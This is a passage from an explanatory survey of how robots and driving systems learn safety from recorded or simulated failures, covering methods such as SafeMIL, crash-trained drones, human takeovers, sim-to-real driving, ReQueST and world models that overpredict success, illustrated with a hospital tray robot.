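where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a policy cloned from the whole dataset, and α sets the scale. If the cloned policy would take a recorded action 20 percent of the time and the new policy takes it 40 percent of the time, the logarithm is 0.69. If the new policy takes it 10 percent of the time, the logarithm is −0.69. Training raises the scores of desirable runs and lowers those of undesirable ones.

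Directly minimising the log-probability of bad actions would be unstable, because it has no lower limit and the learner could keep improving its result forever by making one bad action rarer. TraC passes the score through a function that flattens out, so a run the policy already avoids has little further effect.

Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on each group of runs alone, on three tasks. With only undesirable runs, the policy earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs, since it had learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. It did fairly well with only desirable runs and best with both. This agrees with the RedFlow results on task failures, where pushing the policy away from bad actions helped only when it also had better actions to move towards.

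### Learning from a label on the whole run

A safety critic needs to know which recorded states broke a rule, but people often find it much easier to label a whole run unsafe than to mark the exact moments. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) estimates the risk of individual steps from labels on whole runs. It uses 50 runs that someone has marked as risky and 200 unlabelled runs, some risky and some not, without recorded rewards or costs.

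The method compares groups of runs. It draws a group from the risky set and another from the unlabelled set, then adjusts the estimated cost of each step so that the risky group has the higher total. The comparison is informative only if the unlabelled group contains at least one safe run, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ,

where α is the share of safe runs in the unlabelled set and K is the group size. If a fifth of the unlabelled runs are safe, the probability is 20 percent for single runs, 83 percent for groups of 8 and 97 percent for groups of 16. SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled runs, with much less weight on those that have a high estimated cost.

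Suppose a nurse marks 50 of the tray robot's trips as too rough. Most steps in those trips were probably fine, and similar steps also occur in the ordinary trips, so the learner has little reason to assign them a high cost. Fast turns close to people are more common in the marked trips, so their estimated cost rises.

In tests on six DSRL tasks, SafeMIL was safer than the alternatives on three running and swimming tasks with speed limits, without losing reward. On the three navigation tasks, it was safest on one, about as safe as the alternatives on another, and less safe than a competing method on the third.

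Burnwal and colleagues took the risky runs from the quarter with the highest costs and the safe runs from the quarter with the lowest, and left out the runs in between. This made risky and safe runs easier to tell apart than they would be in most logs. A nurse labelling real trips would face many borderline cases.

### How many violations are enough?

The amount of failure data used in published work varies widely. For Object Extraction, Recovery RL used 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them with violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that 1,000 steps still worked well, and that smaller set contained only about 18 steps with violations if the share was the same. The robot did much worse with fewer than 1,000 steps. SafeMIL used 50 labelled runs, while FARL used at least 20,000 steps of failure data for each simulated task.

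The variety of recorded failures probably matters more than their number. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend recordings that break the rules in many different ways. If one kind of failure makes up 1 percent of all failures and the recordings are a random sample, there is an 83 percent chance that 18 recordings include no example of it, and a 3 percent chance that 363 include none. But staged failures are not a random sample. A controller that always steers into the nearest obstacle could produce a million collisions without one example of a tray sliding off during a sharp turn.

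The examples also have to match the rule the robot must follow. A critic trained on blocks tilting by 15 degrees may learn to recognize the states that lead to that tilt very well, but it has no information about how much worse it would be to drop a block on someone's hand. This matters for catastrophes because all the failures in these experiments were simulated or mild.

### Wrong and missing labels

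Missing failure labels make a critic react too late. Suppose that half the recorded falls down the stairs are labeled 0, like ordinary ends of a trip. The average risk at the moment of the fall is 0.5 instead of 1. For a robot that always continues forward, the risks of the moves from C, B and A become 0.4, 0.32 and 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot reacts two steps before the fall instead of five.

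Such errors are easy to make. In the Recovery RL experiments on a physical robot, a neural network was used to detect collisions from the arm's joint positions and other readings. Any light collisions it missed would have entered the critic's training data as safe steps.

False labels can be worse when they make dangerous runs look safe and rewarding. Liu and colleagues simulated this by relabelling some high-cost runs as low-cost and increasing their rewards. Several algorithms were very sensitive to this. CPQ, for example, earned much less reward and incurred higher costs on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks as the number of false labels grew.

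SafeMIL tolerates a milder kind of error. It was also trained on short segments of the risky runs, many of which presumably contained nothing dangerous. On the one task where the segment length was varied, a group size of 128 kept the costs about the same even with single-step segments. The labels on the whole runs were still correct, so this doesn't show that the method would work if a nurse marked the wrong trips.

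### When there are no unsafe examples

Failures can also help a learner recognise unsafe actions in new tasks. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that first learn general skills from recordings of many tasks and then use those skills to practise new ones. Skills learned only from safe recordings can still be unsafe, because the models that generate them can assign a high probability to actions unlike any in their training data, including dangerous ones. Pessimistic methods that use similar models to keep a policy close to the data could have the same problem.

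SAFER trains its model on both kinds of recording, making safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. It also summarizes the current situation from recent camera images, because the same movement may be safe near one object and dangerous near another. The test tasks resembled the board game *Operation*, in which a player must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides.

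On six of these tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 61 percent of attempts with SAFER and 16 percent with PARROT, an earlier method that learns only from positive examples. Across 300,000 practice steps in total, SAFER had 2,840 violations and PARROT had 10,539. The unsafe examples were not enough without the summary of the situation. When Slack and colleagues removed that summary on two of the tasks, success never exceeded 10 percent and violations were frequent.

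According to the SAFER paper, the method may struggle to learn safety rules that carry over to new situations if unsafe data can be neither collected from past failures nor simulated. An ordinary safety critic can fail on a log with no recorded violations for the same reason as FISOR. Every state can look safe, so the recovery policy may never take over.

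## Can failures be recorded without real damage?

A safety critic is trained on recorded violations, but nobody may injure a patient to collect them. Engineers can sometimes record a milder version of the violation, as Recovery RL did with tilted blocks. They can also build a robot that survives its own crashes, stop a robot just before it does harm, or crash it in a hand-built simulation.

The value of a mild failure depends on whether the policy's inputs just before it resemble those before a severe one. Suppose engineers fit the tray robot with foam bumpers and let it bump into walls at 0.2 metres per second. A camera image from a metre away looks much the same at any speed, so the robot can learn to recognise walls from these bumps. But the robot can stop in 4 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second, and it needs a metre at 1 metre per second. A policy that receives only the image could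 learn that 10 centimetres from a wall is still safe, even at the higher speed. Adding speed to the policy's inputs would let it distinguish the two cases, but it would still have no recorded example of a fast approach.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

For *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected crashes in bulk by flying a small hobby drone inside a protective hull that was cheap and easy to replace. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered an impact. A camera-based tracking system then guided it back to its starting point, where it picked another direction. In about 40 hours of flight across 20 indoor environments, it collided with objects 11,500 times.

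Gandhi and colleagues rejected two other ways of collecting crashes. A pilot could have flown the drone into objects, but human intuition would have biased the choice of crashes. The researchers could also have let the drone navigate with a system that builds a map and locates the drone in it, and saved the flights that failed. This would have produced few crashes, and they would have reflected the particular weaknesses of mapping systems. Flying in random directions avoids both problems but produces only simple flights. The researchers so added a second round, in which the drone flew with the policy it had learned so far and crashed only where that policy failed.

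They labelled the start of each recording as safe and the end as near-collision, and ignored the images in between. A neural network learned from these labels to judge whether the drone should keep flying straight. In flight, the software applied the network to the whole camera image and to its left and right parts. If the way ahead looked safe enough, the drone flew on while turning gently towards the safer side. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

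The table gives the average distance, in metres, that the drone flew before a collision, from five flights per method in each place. A flight also ended if the drone started circling on the spot.

| Environment | Best straight line | Depth estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
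| Entrance hall (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

In every place tested, the drone trained on crashes flew farther than one steered by estimated distances, and in the two hallways it also flew farther than human pilots. Near glass, the distance estimates often placed the nearest obstacle too far away. The crash data included collisions with glass, which a careful pilot's log would lack. However, the distance estimator had learned from different images, and no version of the drone learned only from safe flights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the crash data helped. The drone trained on crashes still crashed or started circling every 22 to 115 metres on average, which is tolerable only if it has a protective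 hull.

These recordings pass the resemblance test for obstacles that a similar drone approaches at a similar speed, because the hull affects the damage from a crash without changing the view beforehand. They don't record severity, since hitting a curtain and hitting someone's face would get the same label. Padding also protects the robot more than the people around it, so the hospital could not let a foam-covered tray robot run into patients at random.

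### Slow collisions and piloted rescues

Engineers can also make collisions milder by making the robot slow down wherever it might crash. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used the formula

collision cost = λ × v² × P,

where v is the robot's speed, λ sets the weight of collisions against the task, and P is a cautious estimate of the probability of a collision. Several neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, produce the estimate, and the method raises it when they disagree. Suppose their average output is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12 percent. If their outputs have a standard deviation of 2 and the designers add one standard deviation for caution, the output becomes 0 and the probability 50 percent. The collision cost is then about four times as high, and the robot has to halve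 its speed to bring it back down.

A real drone first learned from six piloted flights. Two ended in crashes, and four went safely round an obstacle. The drone then practised with a pilot ready to take over if a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. By that count, the cautious version had far fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed. In another experiment, Kahn and colleagues let a radio-controlled car crash at full speed, with a target speed of 1.2 metres per second. The cautious version had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, based on two runs per version.

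Slow collisions have the same weakness as the bumps with foam. The networks receive the planned speed as an input, so until the robot has driven fast, their warnings about fast approaches are extrapolated from slow ones. A takeover just before a fast crash avoids this problem because the recording includes the approach at its real speed.

### Learning from every takeover

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a sidewalk robot with human takeovers as the only reward signal. A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomous driving when it hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. This happened 1,926 times in 17.4 kilometres of driving, or about once every 9 metres.

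A neural network receives the current camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and predicts the probability of a takeover at each step. The robot follows the plan with the lowest total predicted probability and keeps replanning as it moves. In training, every step after a takeover also counts as a takeover, regardless of what the robot might have done next. This treats the takeover itself as a failure, like recording an error as a failure even though a nurse caught it.

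On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 metres for behaviour cloning and 2 metres for another reinforcement learning method. Cloning was at a disadvantage because much of its training data came from robots that needed frequent rescues, although Kahn and colleagues removed the last 2 metres before each takeover. In a separate test on 1.3 kilometres of sidewalk, further training raised the distance from 101 to 218 metres, but the extra data came from the same stretch, so some of the gain may not carry over to other places.

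A takeover log still lacks the outcome. Rolling into an empty driveway and rolling in front of a lorry each count as one takeover.

A proximity sensor could trigger the label instead of a person. In *Collision Replay*, Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey (2021) trained models in simulation to predict the time to a collision. They suggest that where real collisions are unsafe, a sensor reading of less than 10 centimetres could replace the collision. The model would then learn the distance to a near-collision instead. Engineers can correct for this fixed offset, but people intervene at varying distances.

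### When the takeover comes at the wrong time

At 1 metre per second, the tray robot has to start braking 1 metre from a wall. If a nurse always stops it at 2 metres, failure seems to begin at 2 metres, and the robot may learn to stay farther from walls than it needs to.

If the nurse waits until 0.6 metres and a method labels only the last three steps as bad, at ten steps per second, those steps cover 0.9 to 0.6 metres. The method therefore treats the 1-metre mark, where the robot should have started braking, as safe.

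Experience affects when operators intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve problems alone. The timing also differed between scenarios. The robot's failures involved getting stuck, so the size of the effect may differ for imminent collisions, and only five participants were experienced.

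When a supervisor takes over late, a robot can learn to escape danger without learning to stay out of it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on its path. They tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the supervisor and the same amount of data for each delay. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

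Their human supervisors also reacted late in a driving simulator. Some missed the moment to intervene, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a related pattern in real intervention data, where people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted when they would take over, so blaming that action would often be wrong.

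Zhu and colleagues therefore asked supervisors to grade each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already become unavoidable. Their method learns a cost function by comparing stretches of driving. It is trained to assign a higher cost to a stretch that led to a takeover than to one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for a policy that only copied the corrections. A third method, which treated driving as good if it did not lead to a takeover, failed in every run. The new method's failure rate rose to 58 percent when the grades were less accurate.

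Inconsistent takeover timing can also lead a critic to learn false associations. If a cautious nurse works on the children's ward and a relaxed one on the surgical ward, the same driving will lead to more takeovers on the children's ward. A camera-based critic may then learn that the bright murals there predict danger.

Software can make the timing of takeovers more regular. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program takes over a simulated car if, among other triggers, it predicts a collision within one second. The program also labels the second before each takeover with a warning in words, because no expert was driving then and there are no correct actions to copy. The complete method increased the average time to collision by 11.76 percent over the model it started from, though that figure includes the effect of other changes to the training. In *TimelyDAgger*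 (2026), software requests takeovers and adjusts its threshold for requesting them based on how earlier ones went.

### Crashes added to recorded drives

A simulator can include the collision that a takeover would prevent on the road. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) started with about 60 days of expert driving that contained no real collisions. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve that passed through the new point and returned to the original path, so the altered recording contains a deviation and a recovery. They removed curves too tight to drive but kept those where the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

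To keep the network from learning to copy these collisions, training adds a penalty for overlap with other objects. The penalty sums the probabilities that the car will be at each map point occupied by another object, then divides by the total number of points on the map. Altered examples get a tenth of the normal weight. For a random half of all examples, training ignores the recorded driving and uses only the penalty and similar terms.

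Bansal and colleagues tested versions of the network in 20 simulated encounters with a parked car. The complete version hit the car in 10 percent of them. Every other version hit it about half the time, including some that had both the altered recordings and the penalty but still imitated every example. In another test, the network's car started off-centre before a bend. A network trained only on the original recordings never recovered, adding altered recordings raised the recovery rate to 50 percent, and the complete version always recovered. But when it approached a much slower car, the complete version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The researchers also used it to drive a real car but did not report a failure rate.

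In ChauffeurNet, simulated collisions easily resemble real ones because the policy never receives a camera image. Separate software turns the scene into a map with boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so simulated and real collisions both appear as overlapping boxes. The boxes also leave out details that matter in a severe crash, such as whether someone is opening the door of a parked car.

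Faking a failure safely is harder when the policy relies on camera images. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) redrew recorded images as they would look from a slightly different position. The errors in the redrawn images grew with the distance from the original path, and the policy learned to use those errors to choose its steering. A real car that drifts off course produces no such errors, so the redrawn images clearly fail the resemblance test. To fix this, the researchers added noise that limited how much information the policy could extract from each image.

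The policy then passed all 44 simulated steering tests, compared with 13 for one trained only on the original recordings. Drivers used it on 47,047 real trips, but the study reports only how long it was switched on, not how often it made dangerous mistakes. The redrawn scenes are realistic only within about 4 metres of the original position, and other drivers in them do not react. Learned simulators can relax these limits but introduce new errors. *SimScale* (2025) adds reacting vehicles to altered drives but removes the versions that collide or leave the road, so its data, unlike ChauffeurNet's, includes recoveries but no crashes.

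### From a simulator to a real road

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, directly measured transfer from simulation to real roads. They trained a policy by trial and error in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator, and used it to drive a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no further training. The van completed 18 of 20 trials following another vehicle, 16 of 20 passing a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign, sometimes with pedestrians nearby. A safety driver had to intervene in four of the stop-sign trials.

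The policy had first learned from a perfect overhead view, but the van had to reconstruct that view from one front camera. In a simulator test, the reconstructed road overlapped the true road by 35 percent, measured as shared area divided by combined area. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the overlap was below 1 percent. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy further in the simulator, replacing the perfect view with the distorted one that the van would produce.

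The trials were easier than ordinary driving. The van travelled at no more than 15 kilometres per hour, on simple roads and on a single day. With 15 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 51 to 91 percent. In denser simulated traffic, success fell from 57 to 27 percent when the policy had the van's view and controls instead of perfect ones. In simulated towns the policy had not seen in training, success was at most 10 percent.

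What the policy learned in simulation mattered as well as the view. A second policy went through the same adaptation, but its training reward could not reliably distinguish a temporary obstacle from a car in traffic. It completed only 14, 5 and 2 trials in the three situations, out of 20 in each, and the safety driver intervened in 16 of its stop-sign trials.

### Checking resemblance before a crash

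Engineers can use recordings from one route to test another. Suppose the hospital trains a critic on thousands of simulated falls down a staircase, and staff also have a few recordings of real robots that they stopped at the top of the stairs. Engineers can run the critic on those recordings to check the simulation without letting a real robot fall. If the critic gives no warning, the simulated staircase has failed the resemblance test.

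Huang and colleagues ran a similar check before their road trials, by feeding recorded camera images from the van to the policy without letting it drive. When the system detected a hazard, the policy's chosen speed fell from about 32 to 33 kilometres per hour by only 0.7 near an obstacle and 2.4 near a pedestrian. Such a small change would not stop a van, so Huang and colleagues treat the check as evidence that the policy responds to hazards, but not that it responds well enough.

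## Can a learned model supply the failures that the data lack?

A robot can crash harmlessly in a hand-built simulator, but someone has to program how the floor, the tray and the patient behave. A model learned from recordings could replace that work. PROCO and FARL already use such models to predict a short way ahead. If the model were accurate near danger, the tray robot could fall down simulated stairs many times without approaching real ones. But the recordings come from people who stayed away from the stairs, so they contain no falls for the model to learn from.

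### ReQueST: rating hypothetical accidents

ReQueST is a method for learning about danger from predicted behaviour. In its safest form, it works as follows:

1. People explore the environment carefully, and a dynamics model learns from their recordings.
2. The dynamics model generates hypothetical trajectories, including some that end badly.
3. People rate these trajectories, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings.
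4. The software searches for trajectories with very high or very low predicted ratings, and people rate those too. High predictions expose bad behaviour that the reward model mistakenly likes, while low ones supply examples of danger.
5. The agent uses both models to plan its actions.

In the original version, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained the dynamics model on random movements in simple two-dimensional tasks, rather than on careful exploration. They acknowledged that random movement may enter unsafe states, but argued that one model could then be used for many tasks. They used a program in place of human raters.

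In ReQueST's navigation test, the agent practised in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never got caught. Agents that learned only from ratings of real practice got caught 75 percent of the time. But ReQueST could select any position on the map for people to rate, whether or not the dynamics model predicted a way to get there. The result supports asking people about dangerous places, but it doesn't show that a model can predict how an agent ends up in one.

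Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, used real people and a harder environment, a 3D game in which an agent collects apples on a platform with no walls. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the game, with instructions to go everywhere but not fall off, and produced 15,000 recordings. Contractors spent another 10 person-hours rating 700 short predicted clips by drawing a curve for each that showed how well the agent was doing at each moment.

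During training, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning method, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors, so more careful people could have reduced them further. However, the standard method collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. ReQueST also took about 15 minutes on 50 machines to plan 15 seconds of play, which would be far too slow for a robot in a corridor.

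### Why safe recordings were enough at the cliff edge

The contractors made mistakes, so the dynamics model's training data included some falls. Rahtz and colleagues therefore deleted every recording with a safety violation, trained a new dynamics model and collected new ratings. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a model can help an agent avoid a danger that the model's training data don't contain.

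The rating instructions probably explain much of this result. Contractors had to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, even if it didn't fall. The dynamics model therefore had to be accurate only about the approach, which careful explorers had recorded many times, and not about the fall. PROCO's stricter safety rule similarly treats a position near the wall as a violation.

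Some failures happen without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe grip differs very little from one that drops the cup. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain. Alternatively, the agent might stay safe by keeping to behaviour that people rated highly. That would not work in their second environment, where the agent had to avoid touching red blocks between it and the apples.

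The model also made visible errors. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had to score unrecognisable images 0, which is neutral. A pessimistic learner would avoid situations that produced such images, but this agent had no reason to. As in the ATAC experiments, the researchers chose some settings by running trial agents, which would be risky on a real robot.

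### How a model can ignore the action

A model can fit a safe log perfectly and still be useless for predicting accidents. Suppose the hospital staff braked every time the tray robot approached a wall, so every recorded approach ends with the robot stopped. A model that predicts a stop whenever the robot approaches a wall makes no errors on this log, even if it ignores the brake command as an input. It may therefore predict a stop even when the robot accelerates toward the wall.

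Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, state this mathematically. Let f(x, a) be a model's prediction for situation x and action a, and suppose the log contains only one action, π(x), for each situation. Then the model

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action but has exactly the same error on the log. A trained network may still learn to use the action, because similar situations in the log may contain different actions. But fitting the log doesn't require it.

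A model must use the action to predict the outcomes of two recordings that start the same way but end differently. Suppose a robot approaches a wall twice at the same speed, and the operator brakes the first time and accelerates into the wall the second time. A model that ignores the action has to give both attempts the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50 percent, which gives a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each attempt. A model that uses the action could predict 90 percent for braking and 10 percent for accelerating, which would reduce the loss to about 0.11.

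### How optimism is measured

Xu and colleagues tested whether current robot world models have this problem. They took recordings of successful attempts at simulated household tasks and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. They then ran each altered sequence in the simulator to see whether it failed. On one set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

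The tested model, Cosmos Policy, predicts future images and a value for the expected outcome. Its *optimism* is the percentage of verified failures to which it assigns a value above 0.5. For the publicly released version, this was 79 percent. The average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes, so the values barely distinguished the two.

A model that always predicted failure would show no optimism, so Xu and colleagues also counted false alarms, or successes with a value of 0.5 or less. A third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 50 percent with guessing.

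Their repair, CureWM, continues training the model on altered sequences with known results. It added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from LIBERO-Goal. The table compares it with a baseline given the same amount of extra training on only the standard data.

| Task set | Optimism, baseline → CureWM | False alarms | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 50% → 74% |
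| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 52% → 63% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 48% → 49% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model became much better at recognising failures but also mistook more successes for failures. On LIBERO-10, it predicted failure for nearly everything, so its predictions had almost no optimistic bias, and after the repair they were close to chance.

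The fall to 30 percent was the best result from four training runs, which averaged 38 percent. Most of the test sequences came from demonstrations whose original, successful versions were in the model's training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from new demonstrations. The baseline's predictions were too optimistic for 28 percent of those 53, and CureWM's for 11 percent.

Learning about one kind of failure did not reliably help with another. When Xu and colleagues left early releases out of the added data, optimism about them still fell from 52 to 23 percent in one of two test groups, but when they left out wrist tilts, optimism about those rose from 58 to 70 percent in the same group. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model trained on dropped trays would predict a fall down the stairs.

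### The robot-arm test

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a physical arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. The training data for CureWM included 90 failed attempts with altered actions, while the baseline learned only from successes. Both models then predicted videos of 30 failures from new demonstrations. The researchers compared images using a neural network's compressed descriptions of them, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its last image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. The baseline made 27 optimistic predictions out of 30, and CureWM made 10.

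For 15 failures, three people also judged the videos predicted by CureWM and by a model that had adapted to the scene but had no repair. They did not know which model had produced each video. By majority vote, 8 of the unrepaired model's videos showed a success, compared with none of CureWM's. The automatic measure had counted 13 for the unrepaired model and 6 for CureWM, so it overstated the optimism of both models but ranked them in the same order.

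The repair did not transfer from cups to picking up cubes. Better predictions also didn't make the simulated robot more successful. Across the four LIBERO task sets, it completed 96.6 percent of tasks with CureWM and 96.8 percent with the baseline. On another set of simulated tasks, one version of the repair made the model slightly better at detecting failures but reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts.

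### Why altered successes helped more than fresh failures

A robot that is still learning produces failures anyway, so training the world model on them would be convenient. Xu and colleagues compared failures from a policy's own runs with failures made by altering successful recordings. They ran the released policy 8,000 times, recorded 238 failures, and selected 140 of them to compare with 140 made by alteration. Both sets had the same number of failures from each task, and both were used with the same successful recordings and the same amount of training.

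| Extra failures in training | Average value for failures | Average value for successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered successes | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures made the model more pessimistic about everything. The altered successes lowered its predictions mainly for actions that really failed.

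The shared start is a likely reason. An altered recording matches a successful one until the actions change, so the model has to use the actions to explain why the results differ. A fresh failure usually differs from the nearest success in many ways, so the model could link failure to some other difference. About half of the selected policy failures had a successful attempt from the same starting position, but in each of those pairs the robot's first action was different. All the fresh failures also ran until the time limit, so their endings don't show when the mistake happened.

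Xu and colleagues don't claim that the shared start explains the whole difference, since the two sets also contained different kinds of failure. The test also favoured the altered successes, because the researchers had made the test failures the same way. A test on the policy's own failures might have produced a smaller gap.

Running the altered actions was important because most of them still succeeded. Labelling them all as failures, without using the real results, produced a gap of 0.103 on new recordings, compared with 0.282 for CureWM after the same longer training. The model trained on these labels appeared to overestimate success less on its training failures, but only because it also predicted failure for many successes.

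This repair needs someone to cause the failures first, which is acceptable with a plastic cup or in a simulator, but not with a patient. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the altered actions. Its model generates several possible videos for each altered sequence, and training rewards those that follow the commanded movement and look physically plausible. But a plausible video can still show the wrong result. If the tray robot turns sharply, the tray might slide off or stay on, and both videos could look realistic. Only a real turn or an accurate simulator can show which one is correct.

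### Did Prophet learn failures from successes alone?

Prophet seems to contradict the evidence of optimism. It is a world model that generates videos of a robot's future from a first image and a planned sequence of actions. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted it to BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings, using only successful demonstrations. They report that it still produced realistic failures, in which the gripper stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching an object.

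"Only successful demonstrations" describes just the last stage of Prophet's training, on BRIDGE. Prophet had already trained on more than 31 million trajectories sampled from four sources of robot data, AgiBot, DROID, LIBERO and parts of Open-X. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether these included failed attempts. They excluded some parts of Open-X because of blurry video, poor grippers or unreliable position data, but don't mention removing failures. Prophet may therefore have seen many failures before it was trained on BRIDGE. It also produced failures on LIBERO, but its LIBERO training data included attempts by a learned policy, some of which had probably failed.

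The evidence for the BRIDGE failures is a set of example videos. Nobody ran the same actions on a robot to check whether they would have failed that way. The examples are also fairly easy to predict from successes. Every successful grasp includes moments when the gripper is near the object but not touching it, and the object stays where it is. A model can learn from those moments that an object doesn't move when the gripper stops short of it. Recordings of successes contain much less information about what happens when a cup hits the floor.

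Prophet was still useful for training. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies inside it and used a separate vision-language model to judge whether each predicted attempt succeeded. Average success on four tasks with a real arm then rose by 25 to 30 percentage points, depending on the policy. On LIBERO, training in Prophet raised success from 79.9 to 84.5 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for training in the hand-built simulator. The simulator runs were longer and used true rewards, so errors in Prophet's predictions account for only part of the difference.

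These results show that the predictions were good enough to improve task performance, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents. Zhang and colleagues also did not trust the generated failures for every purpose. They tried altering successful actions and using the resulting videos as examples of failure to train a model that judges success, but dropped the idea because the model learned to recognise the style of the altered videos instead of the failures.

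The people who recorded the real-arm demonstrations sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through an attempt. Prophet occasionally predicts similar adjustments, so objects move as if someone had helped. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of how closely the model follows its data, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a hospital. A model trained on trips in which nurses kept catching the tray robot could learn that the robot always stops before the wall. A policy that practised in that model might then fail to stop the robot when no nurse is there to catch it.

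### Recording failures before generating more

Newer projects tend to give the world model real or simulated failures from the start. For example, in *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturb a simulated robot with noisy controls, moved objects and scripted errors, which produces obvious failures such as knocked-over objects. They also save attempts by half-trained policies, which often only just fail.

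WorldGuide first trains its model to predict what happens in both successful and failed attempts. It then pairs each successful stretch with a similar-looking stretch from a failed attempt at the same task, close to the moment when things went wrong. Training adds a penalty of

max(0, 0.7 − d),

where d is the distance between the model's predictions for the two stretches. The penalty disappears once the predictions are at least 0.7 apart, so the model learns to separate outcomes that look alike. Finally, the robot's policy learns to choose actions whose predicted results resemble a success. The robot no longer needs the world model once training is over.

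Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.4 percent on LIBERO, compared with 97.2 percent for VLA-JEPA, a similar method that learned only from expert demonstrations. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the failures may not explain the whole improvement. These success rates also don't measure safety.

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses a world model to generate more failures from those recorded on a real robot. The robot's two arms pick up a reel of electronic components, pass it from one to the other and place it on a stack. FailureGen takes the arm movements from a recorded failure and inserts them into the scene of a successful recording. The world model, which was trained on both kinds of recording, then generates a video of what would happen. If the reel fell outside a bin in the recorded failure, the generated video might show it falling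 onto a table.

The generated video doesn't always show the intended failure, so software labels what it actually shows and people check the result. From 108 attempts, Santhosh and colleagues obtained 75 usable failure clips, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. They then trained a failure detector with and without these clips:

| Training data for the detector | Failures detected | False alarms in clean runs |
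|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real recordings and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

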